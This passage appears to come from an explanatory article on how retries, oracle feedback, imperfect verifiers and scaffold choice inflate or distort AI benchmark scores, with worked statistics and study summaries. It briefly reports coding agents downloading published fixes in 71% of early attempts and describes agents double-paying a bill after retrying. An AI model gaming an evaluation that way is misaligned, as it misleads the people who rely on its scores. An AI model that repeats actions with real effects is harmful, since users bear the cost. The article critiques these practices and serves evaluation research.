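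Extra guesses raise a score only when it counts the best of many attempts. Over 64 runs of the AIME, a blind guesser still averages 0.1%, but its pass@64 score is 6.4%, or about one problem in 15, if it never repeats a number.

### Listing answers without reading the question

Some answers are more common than others, such as small whole numbers in mathematics problems, so a guesser who tries the common ones first does better than $k/M$. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage in *Keep Guessing?* with an enumeration baseline. They counted how often each answer appeared in a benchmark's training questions, then gave the $k$ most common answers to every test question. For the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the list begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5.

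They compared this list with models on 128 MATH problems. They also tried a mixture that takes a few answers from the model and the rest from the list.

| Source of the 1,000 attempts | Problems with a correct answer among them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B | 97% |
| 10 samples from Llama-3-70B and 990 listed answers | 91% |
| 1,000 listed answers | 73% |

The 97% looks less impressive next to the 73% that takes no mathematics at all. Yona and colleagues therefore rescale a model's coverage, its pass@k, by the room that the list leaves:

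$$\frac{\text{coverage of the model} - \text{coverage of the list}}{1 - \text{coverage of the list}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.73}{1 - 0.73} \approx 0.89.$$

A result of 0 means the model did no better than the list, and a negative result means it did worse. Llama's 0.89 is still a good result. The mixture gets 0.67, so ten samples accounted for 18 of the 24 points by which the model beat the list. The other 990 samples added six points, or about eight problems.

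Weaker models did much worse in the comparison with the list. Earlier research had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. That increase is weak evidence that more sampling unlocks a hidden ability, because every Pythia model did worse than listing. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest, Pythia-12B, had reached the correct answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model derived $10 = 4x$ and concluded that $x = 5$, which happened to match the answer key.

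Ten solutions are a small sample, and the result doesn't carry over to stronger models. Yona and colleagues cite an earlier check in which over 90% of 105 correct GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct had valid reasoning. The score alone doesn't show whether the reasoning was valid because, as *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) points out, tests of final answers don't penalise flawed reasoning.

Listing did even better on EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and organisations. With enough attempts, the list overtook all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the training data contains only 52 different answers to questions about which position a footballer plays. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. A sampling method that pushed the model towards varied answers would probably do better against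 the list. The comparison also matters little for tests designed to prevent guessing, like FrontierMath.

### When the answer key decides when to stop

A user with 1,000 answers to a mathematics problem still has to find the right one. Some published systems avoided this difficulty by using oracle feedback during the test, which showed whether their answers matched the true one.

Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (June 2023) that GPT-4 correctly answered all 288 questions in a set drawn from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. GPT-4 scored 90% with a plain prompt. Worked examples raised this to 93%, step-by-step reasoning to 95%, self-criticism to 97%, and prompts that assigned GPT-4 the role of various experts to 100%.

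Each new technique applied only to the questions that GPT-4 had not yet got right, so the score could only go up. A grader, also GPT-4, compared every answer with the official solution, and the model tried again unless the answer got full marks.

Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon published a critique. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), reproduces the grading code they examined. The code allowed 15 graded answers per question, because for each of three expert roles it tried up to three prompts and then up to two rounds of criticism. One of the later prompts asked for feedback on "the following incorrect answer", a label based only on the official solution. About 16% of the questions were multiple choice, and 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one about 99% of the time.

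The study had flaws besides the retries. At least ten of the 288 questions lacked information needed to answer them, so a strict grader could hardly have given more than 96.5%. Some of the worked examples were nearly identical to the test questions. Chowdhuri and colleagues also repeated the plain-prompt test. When they posted their preliminary results, they had marked 96 answers with help from outside experts. About 58% were correct, compared with the 90% that the paper reported for its full set. If the 58% is representative, lenient grading inflated the score more than the retries did. One of the paper's authors withdrew it within ten days, and three MIT professors issued a statement saying that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree (Wccftech, 2023).

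*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a later exam study, shows how to report such results openly. It tried eight prompting strategies on questions from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. GPT-4 was right 65.8% of the time on average, and at least one strategy gave the right answer for 85.1% of questions. A student could rely on the higher figure only if they could tell which of the eight answers was right.

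The same flaw affected research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again. Several papers had reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that these gains depended on using the true answers to decide when to stop. They repeated the procedure on CommonSenseQA, a test with five options per question, and added a baseline that replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the options not yet tried.

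| Procedure on CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Two rounds of self-correction, stopping when right | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Two rounds of random guessing, stopping when right | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Four rounds of random guessing, stopping when right | 100% | 100% |
| Two rounds of self-correction without the true answers | 41.8% | 80.0% |

After a wrong first answer to a five-option question, four options remain, so random guessing without repeats fixes half of the errors on average within two guesses and all of them within four. GPT-4's own corrections did worse than random guessing.

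Checking against the true answers also keeps a model from revising correct first answers. On GSM8K, where random guessing is of little use, revision raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.9% to 84.3% with this check and lowered it to 74.7% without it. Huang and colleagues found that without the check, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

These results are for models from 2023. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, and reasoning models now routinely check their work before they answer. But the objection to the older experiments doesn't depend on how good the models are, because random guesses gained just as much from the same feedback.

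### Checks that let wrong answers through

Programmers can check code without an answer key by running it against tests. Such a verifier is imperfect if some wrong programs pass. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability $p$ and wrong but still passes with probability $f$. If a system keeps trying until something passes, the result is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

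The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

More attempts can lower the share of passing programs that are correct, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. Each attempt at an easy problem is correct 90% of the time and never produces a false pass, meaning a wrong program that passes. Each attempt at a hard problem is correct 2% of the time and produces a false pass 3% of the time. The last column shows the score after subtracting one point for each false pass.

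| Attempts allowed | Right | False passes | Right minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 1.2 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 3.4 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 66.4 | 9.6 | 56.8 |
| No limit | 76.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |

If the same imperfect tests also grade the final programs, the score rises to 100%, but a user who deploys the programs finds bugs in 24 of them.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. They had models write at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, then ran the programs that passed the original tests against much larger test suites. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

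Weaker models produced false passes more often. For some of them, the share of programs passing the original tests that were actually correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt, so no number of retries could have brought them level. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even with free computing. For some models and penalties, it was zero. When the penalty was small, the best number was much higher for some other models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

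Theoretical work often leaves this problem out. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes perfect verification when deriving how pass@k grows with $k$. That is reasonable for a theory, but a developer who uses the resulting curve to predict the value of retries has to check whether the assumption holds.

An agent's retries can cause harm even when it completes the task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run twice, once with the task's own check and once with a stricter program that also reads the log of the agent's actions. A run can pass the first check and fail the second. Among other failures, the stricter program checks for repeated actions that take effect twice, such as when an agent sees an error message, resends a payment, and pays the same bill twice.

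### Retrying as a baseline

If retries alone raise scores, a complicated scaffold should have to beat simple retrying. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared the two on HumanEval's 164 problems in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). Their retry baseline ran GPT-4 up to five times and stopped when a program passed the example tests printed in the problem. Their warming baseline did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. The more complicated scaffolds add debugging, written reflection on mistakes, or a search through many approaches.

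| Set-up with GPT-4 | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB (debugging) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (written reflection) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (search) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

None of the scaffolds did significantly better than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The retries don't count as oracle feedback, because they relied on example tests that a user would also have, and separate tests determined the score. A third baseline, escalation, started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. It scored 85.0% for only $0.27, but fell short of GPT-4, partly because some of the cheap models' programs passed the example tests but failed the scoring tests.

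Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown reflection or debugging to be the cause of the published gains, though they allowed that such techniques might help on harder tasks. GPT-4 solved nine in ten HumanEval problems on its first attempt, which left little room for improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that extra attempts help models of medium skill most, because weak models mostly repeat their failures and strong ones have few left to fix.

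Agents that cost more still tend to score higher. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 agents on designing software specifications and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between score and cost. Claude Opus 5.5 got the top score, 0.447 out of 1, at its maximum effort setting. At a lower setting it got 61% of that score (0.274) for a tenth of the cost. The agents differ in model and reasoning effort, not only in cost, so the correlation doesn't show how retries alone would affect scores.

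### Program search on ARC-AGI-1

Searching can raise a test score even when there are too many possible answers to guess. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC tests, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. With ten colours, even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so guessing is hopeless. But a computer can search through possible rules and test each one on the example pairs.

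The program that won a 2020 contest on the website Kaggle searched for answers without using a language model. It combined hand-written grid operations, such as cropping and recolouring, and kept the combinations that reproduced the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, with three answers allowed for each. ARC Prize later reported that 49% of the puzzles had been solved by at least one of the 2020 entries. That figure is a form of pass@k, since only the answer key could show which entry was right on each puzzle, but it also suggested that brute-force search could solve nearly half the test.

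In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write the candidate rules as Python programs, about 8,000 per puzzle, and reached about 50% on a public set of puzzles. That December, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, using about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had also trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set.

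The example pairs are part of the puzzle, so using them is not oracle feedback, but they are an imperfect verifier. If the blue shape is also the largest in every example, "move the blue shape" and "move the largest shape" both fit, and one of them may fail on the new grid.

Extra search raised o3's score by about 12 points, and its best result cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, in December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle. People who stress elicitation can fairly say that o3's expensive score was an early sign of what cheap runs would soon achieve. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to solve by brute force, and with ARC-AGI-3 the debate shifted to scaffolds.

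### Limits on submissions

Programming contests limit how much a competitor can learn from the judge. An AI system can write any number of programs in private, but it must choose which to submit. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system whose accuracy rose from nearly zero with one sample to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of ten chosen programs was correct. AlphaCode narrowed a million programs to ten by discarding those that failed the example tests and grouping the rest by behavior.

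OpenAI measured the effect of the submission limit in 2024, using a version of its o1 model trained further for programming. On the problems of that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, the model scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, which placed it around the middle of the human contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so its method of choosing programs added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

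The model wrote real solutions to earn the 362 points, but they were selected mostly by the judge's hidden tests. A programmer using the model on a new problem has no such judge and would have got a result closer to the lower score. Within months, a better model no longer needed the relaxed limit to reach gold. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that o3 scored 395 on the same problems with only 50 submissions.

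### When search gives real results

These objections don't apply when the verifier is available to anyone and is sound, meaning that it never passes a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as the main example. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It may reject a good proof that is badly written, but the system can then try again, and any attempt that passes is a valid proof no matter how many failed before it.

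In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the next day after several independent checks. People can judge whether the hypothesis is true without knowing how many attempts Claude made. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different statement. How much credit Claude deserves is a separate question. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*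 (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

Search produces real results only if someone who didn't already know the answer could have run the check used to choose it, and if passing that check establishes that the answer is right. Otherwise, search only raises the score.

| Search | Could a user run the check? | Does a pass settle it? |
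|---|---|---|
| Retries on the MIT questions | No | No, the grader made errors |
| Self-correction guided by true answers | No | Yes |
| Retries on HumanEval | Yes | No |
| Program search on ARC-AGI-1 | Yes | No |
| A proof in Lean | Yes | Yes, if the formal statement is right |

If a user couldn't run the check, evaluators can repeat the test without it and make the system choose one final answer. If a user could run the check but wrong answers sometimes pass, evaluators can let the system search with it and then grade the result with a stricter one, as Stroebl and colleagues did with the larger test suites.

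If the answer to both questions is yes, the result is real, but that doesn't show that the model was responsible for it. In the earlier example of finding a three-digit number from its remainders, anyone can check the answer, but a short loop can also find it without a language model. The enumeration baseline therefore scores 100% on that problem, and a model that solves it by unlimited search has shown very little. By contrast, guessing from a list of common answers would not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

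## Whether changing the scaffold moves scores more than rerunning the test

An agent's score changes a little every time someone runs the test, because a language model picks its words partly at random and one early choice can change the rest of a long task. If a model scores 70% in one scaffold and 74% in another, the second scaffold may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. Rerunning the test with the first scaffold helps to distinguish these explanations.

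Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Starace found in June that changing the scaffold could move one model's score by up to 28 points. Liu and Han reported in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, published in October, that changing the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used the 139 questions in Levels 1 and 2 and gave five models three attempts at each question in three scaffolds. The first was the simple ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and judges whether the answer is good enough. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

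These are the scores on the 86 harder questions, leaving out attempts that a software error ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus's first two scores differ by 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 36 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

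Unequal tools might explain some of the score differences between scaffolds. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so every comparison with ReAct is also a comparison of tools. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Opus's scores differ by only about 1 point, but Gemini's differ by 11 and Haiku's by 26. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter a lot even when the tools are the same.

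The size of the Opus gap also depends on how failed runs are counted. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 didn't finish, all of them with Claude models. Most hit an error from Anthropic's servers that the software couldn't handle. On the harder questions, this error ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater and none in ReAct. Counting those attempts as wrong halves the gap to 14 points. Starace prefers the larger figure because the error was unrelated to the scaffold's quality. However, the error occurred after the software had trimmed a long conversation, so it was probably more common on hard questions. Leaving those attempts out would then make Planner-Actor-Rater look somewhat too good.

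Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, although the preregistered plan had it on. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help less if the model already plans while it reasons, so the results are hard to apply to how most people now use these models.

### How far a rerun moves a score

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), whose results Liu and Han cite, ran each set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing it. A set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

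If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points ($1.5 \times \sqrt{2}$). Two runs of the same scaffold would then differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. Chance gaps grow as more scaffolds are compared. Among seven scaffolds with no real difference between them, the best and worst scores would be about 4 points apart on average.

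### Three coding tools with reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding tool OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed to compare the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between identical runs. The models ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which anyone can run locally, to Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

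All seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had rated hardest. At the median, two runs of the same scaffold gave different outcomes on 13% of these tasks. The figure was also 13% for two different scaffolds, but 26% for two different models in the same scaffold. Averaged over the models, no two scaffolds' scores differed by more than 1.5 points.

Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, which gives twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model. In eight, the 90% confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. The other four involved OpenCode with a Qwen model. The largest differences were with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds.

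The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap between them was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The study has limits. Only four models took the larger set, and the comparison for Claude Opus 5.5 covers 391 tasks, on which it scored at least 93% in every scaffold, so its scores had little room to differ. All three scaffolds are production tools that their developers have refined over many releases, so the results don't cover home-made agents or research prototypes. Caps on time and response length also differed between scaffolds, although Liu and Han checked whether these differences mattered. Finally, a bound of 5 points doesn't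 rule out many advertised gains, such as one vendor's claim that its scaffold beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model.

### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

A comparison of two scaffolds on the same tasks depends only on the tasks where they disagree. If the scaffolds are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With 45 tasks and a disagreement rate of about 14%, there are around six such tasks. The chance that all six favour the same scaffold is

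$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%,$$

which just passes the usual 5% threshold. A split at least as uneven as five to one happens by chance 22% of the time. So one scaffold has to win every disagreement, and lead by 13 points, before the result is even barely significant. If a run happens to produce only five disagreements, no result can be significant.

For larger sets, an approximation is more convenient. If two runs disagree on a share $f$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly $\sqrt{f/n}$. A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected four times out of five.

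| Tasks | Disagreement rate | Standard error | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14% | 5.6 points | none |
| 445 | 14% | 1.8 points | about 5 points |
| 2,700 | 14% | 0.7 points | about 2 points |

For 45 tasks, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of almost 16 points, which is impossible because two runs that disagree on 14% of tasks can't differ by more than 14 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation also shows that no difference is detectable this reliably with 45 tasks. For the larger set, it gives a minimum of 5.2 points.

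Results on the 45 hard tasks are weak evidence about any single model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on those tasks over two runs, but by less than 2 points on the other 445. The 14-point lead may reflect a real difference on hard tasks, or it may be partly chance, because this comparison was picked for having the largest gap among many.

### Same average, different tasks

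Average scores can stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds solved 368, 368 and 369 of the 445 tasks. But swapping one scaffold for another with this model changed the outcome on 7% to 8% of tasks (more than 30), with about as many going from failed to solved as from solved to failed.

Chance alone can make two scaffolds with similar scores solve different tasks. If a model solves a task half of the time, two runs will have different results on it half of the time, even with the same scaffold. But scaffolds can also have different strengths that balance out in the overall score. One may be better at finding the right file in a large project, and another at recovering from a failed test.

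Comparing disagreement rates is a weak way to tell these apart. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ in one scaffold and $q$ in another. The two scaffolds disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, while two runs of the same scaffold disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. The first figure exceeds the average of the other two by

$$(p-q)^2.$$

Because of the squaring, modest differences barely change the disagreement rate. A scaffold that raised the chance of success by 5 points on every task would add only 0.25 points to the rate. One that raised it by 10 points on half of the tasks and lowered it by 10 on the rest would add 1 point and leave the average score unchanged. Liu and Han's finding that swapping scaffolds changes as many outcomes as rerunning the test rules out large effects on many tasks, but not modest ones. Their 5-point bounds are stronger evidence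 about average scores.

They also used the two Qwen models to check whether one scaffold repeatedly beats another on particular tasks. In 12 cases, exactly one of a pair of scaffolds solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, about what chance would produce. Twelve cases are too few to rule out much.

A larger analysis suggests the opposite. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a statistical model to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the language model. Most combinations of scaffold and model ran only once per task, but a scaffold's effect is still detectable if it helps several models on the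 same task.

### Scaffolds compared with models

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a harder coding benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and used it to compare three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and differences between models explained 2.65%. The scaffold explained 0.29%, and how well particular models worked with particular scaffolds explained another 0.36%. The remaining 65% combines luck with everything else specific to one attempt, including any help a scaffold gives on particular tasks. These effects can't be separated because each combination of model and scaffold had only one counted attempt per task.

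The 0.29% share understates how much the scaffold affects scores, because it is a share of the variance in individual passes and failures, most of which averages out over 642 tasks. At the overall success rate of about 94%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points between scaffolds, compared with 3.9 points between models. By this measure, the choice of scaffold mattered about a third as much as the choice of model. Both standard deviations would probably be larger on a test where scores weren't so close to 100%.

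*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered more scaffolds and a different kind of work. It has 300 tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and reflecting the changes in a report, and gives partial credit for each completed part. Ten models attempted each of the 274 tasks that had no images once in each of seven scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

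The gap between the best and worst of seven scores always includes some random variation. If single runs vary as much here as on SWE-bench Verified, about 4 points of each gap would appear even with identical scaffolds. Noise could then account for most of the smallest gaps, but not most of the largest.

Yao and colleagues also made a comparison less affected by chance, choosing the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and testing that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and barely changed the average score. Matching scaffolds to models therefore helped, but much less than the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds suggest.

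### Whether scaffolds agree on the ranking

A scaffold can change the ranking of models if it suits some of them better than others. Hardy and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that would be 1 if two scaffolds ranked models by exactly the same differences, and near 0 if they had nothing in common:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

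Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from differences between models that hold in every scaffold, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ is the variance from models being good at different tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from the fit between model and scaffold, $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, and $n$ is the number of tasks.

The estimates range from 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. They are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. But these two intervals don't overlap, so a result about scaffolds on one benchmark may not hold on another.

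Adding tasks may not help much. As $n$ grows, the terms divided by $n$ vanish and the coefficient approaches $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2)$. If the fit between model and scaffold varies as much as general ability does, the coefficient for agreement between two scaffolds can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks are added. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks of the same kind would improve the reliability of any of the nine model rankings by at most 0.10. Testing in more scaffolds would improve it more. But for someone choosing a complete product, the fit is part of the purchase, and rankings of complete systems from the same data have a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99.

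### Where the large gaps come from

Most of the largest gaps have specific causes, and several of them are faults that someone could fix.

A poor adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, can lower scores. Liu and Han report that Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A careless evaluator could have attributed the 54-point difference to a weakness in the scaffold or even the model.

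Cut-off responses explain much of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. This model sometimes reasoned until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens per response. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, so 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Leaving out tasks where either scaffold hit a limit or lost its run shrinks the gap with Claude Code from 7.9 points to 3.4. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase just short of statistical significance.

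A scaffold's tools can also differ from the ones a model tends to call. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1% in OpenCode and 25.9% in a scaffold called Goose on Yao and colleagues' office tasks. In the runs they inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, nearly always a tool for reading files that OpenCode provides. Other models in Goose read files through the command line. Qwen often failed to recover even after finding another way to open the files, so the missing tool was only part of the problem.

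The largest gaps arise when scaffolds differ in how much of the task they do themselves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection test on which two leading models scored 97.5 and a script without any language model scored 96.8, because the scaffold handled retries, pagination and duplicate removal. When the models had to do this work themselves and the grader checked the actual data, their scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a 0-to-1 scale.

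These causes explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and Han compared finished products that all give a model adequate tools to edit code and run commands, and found mostly small differences. Starace compared scaffolds with different means of searching the web, on questions that depend on web research, and found large differences. Similarly, METR found that Claude Code had no measurable advantage over a simple loop on tasks where both gave the model the basic tools it needed.

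Haiku's 26-point gap on GAIA is between scaffolds with the same tools, so tools don't explain it, and it is far too large to be rerun noise. The evidence conflicts on which models are most sensitive to the scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' results, stronger models varied less between scaffolds. The same was true of the three Claude models on GAIA's easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap.

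### What scaffolds do to cost

Scaffolds that solve the same number of tasks can still differ in cost. The table shows the average cost per task for the most expensive scaffold divided by the average for the cheapest.

| Model and test | Scaffolds | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hard coding tasks | 3 | 3.2 and 4.0 in two runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 274 office tasks | 7 | 3.5 |
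| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hard coding tasks | 3 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 445 coding tasks | 3 | 1.03 |

At every step, the scaffold sends the model a fixed set of instructions and tool descriptions, which takes about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Each step also resends the conversation history, so the cost grows with the number of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest. It needed 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code.

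Scaffolds that cost more or used more tokens didn't reliably produce better results. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but the difference in success (41 against 36 out of 90 attempts) was within the noise. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold Nanobot cost three times as much as OpenClaw and fully completed fewer tasks, 24.8% against 31.0%. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, though the scores were within 2 points of each other.

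Differences in how many tokens scaffolds use can lead to different scores when a test has a tight token limit. Without a limit, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 83% in all three coding scaffolds. Liu and Han then rescored the finished runs, counting any attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. The scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. An agent told about the limit might have written fewer tokens, but a scaffold comparison clearly depends on the limit.

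### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would compare ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor with Claude Code and OpenCode on both GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, using several current models with reasoning switched on. Every scaffold would run once with its own tools and once with a common set. Each scaffold's developers would check its adapter beforehand on separate tasks, and the evaluators would record every attempt that stopped because it reached a limit.

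Each combination would also need several reruns. If most disagreements are due to chance, $r$ runs per scaffold reduce the standard error to about $\sqrt{f/(rn)}$. Detecting a 2-point difference on the 445 coding tasks would then take six or seven runs per scaffold. Detecting a 5-point difference on the 139 GAIA questions would take four if reruns disagree on about 15% of them.

If Opus's 28-point gap shrank to a few points once ReAct had the same tools, tool access would be the main explanation, and evaluators could worry less about how a scaffold divides the work. If the gap persisted with equal tools and reasoning turned on, the small differences between coding products would look like a special case, and a GAIA score from a single scaffold would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

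## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over which scaffold should count

In 2026, a public dispute arose over which scaffold should count on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, ran both tests and published both scores.

### How the games are scored

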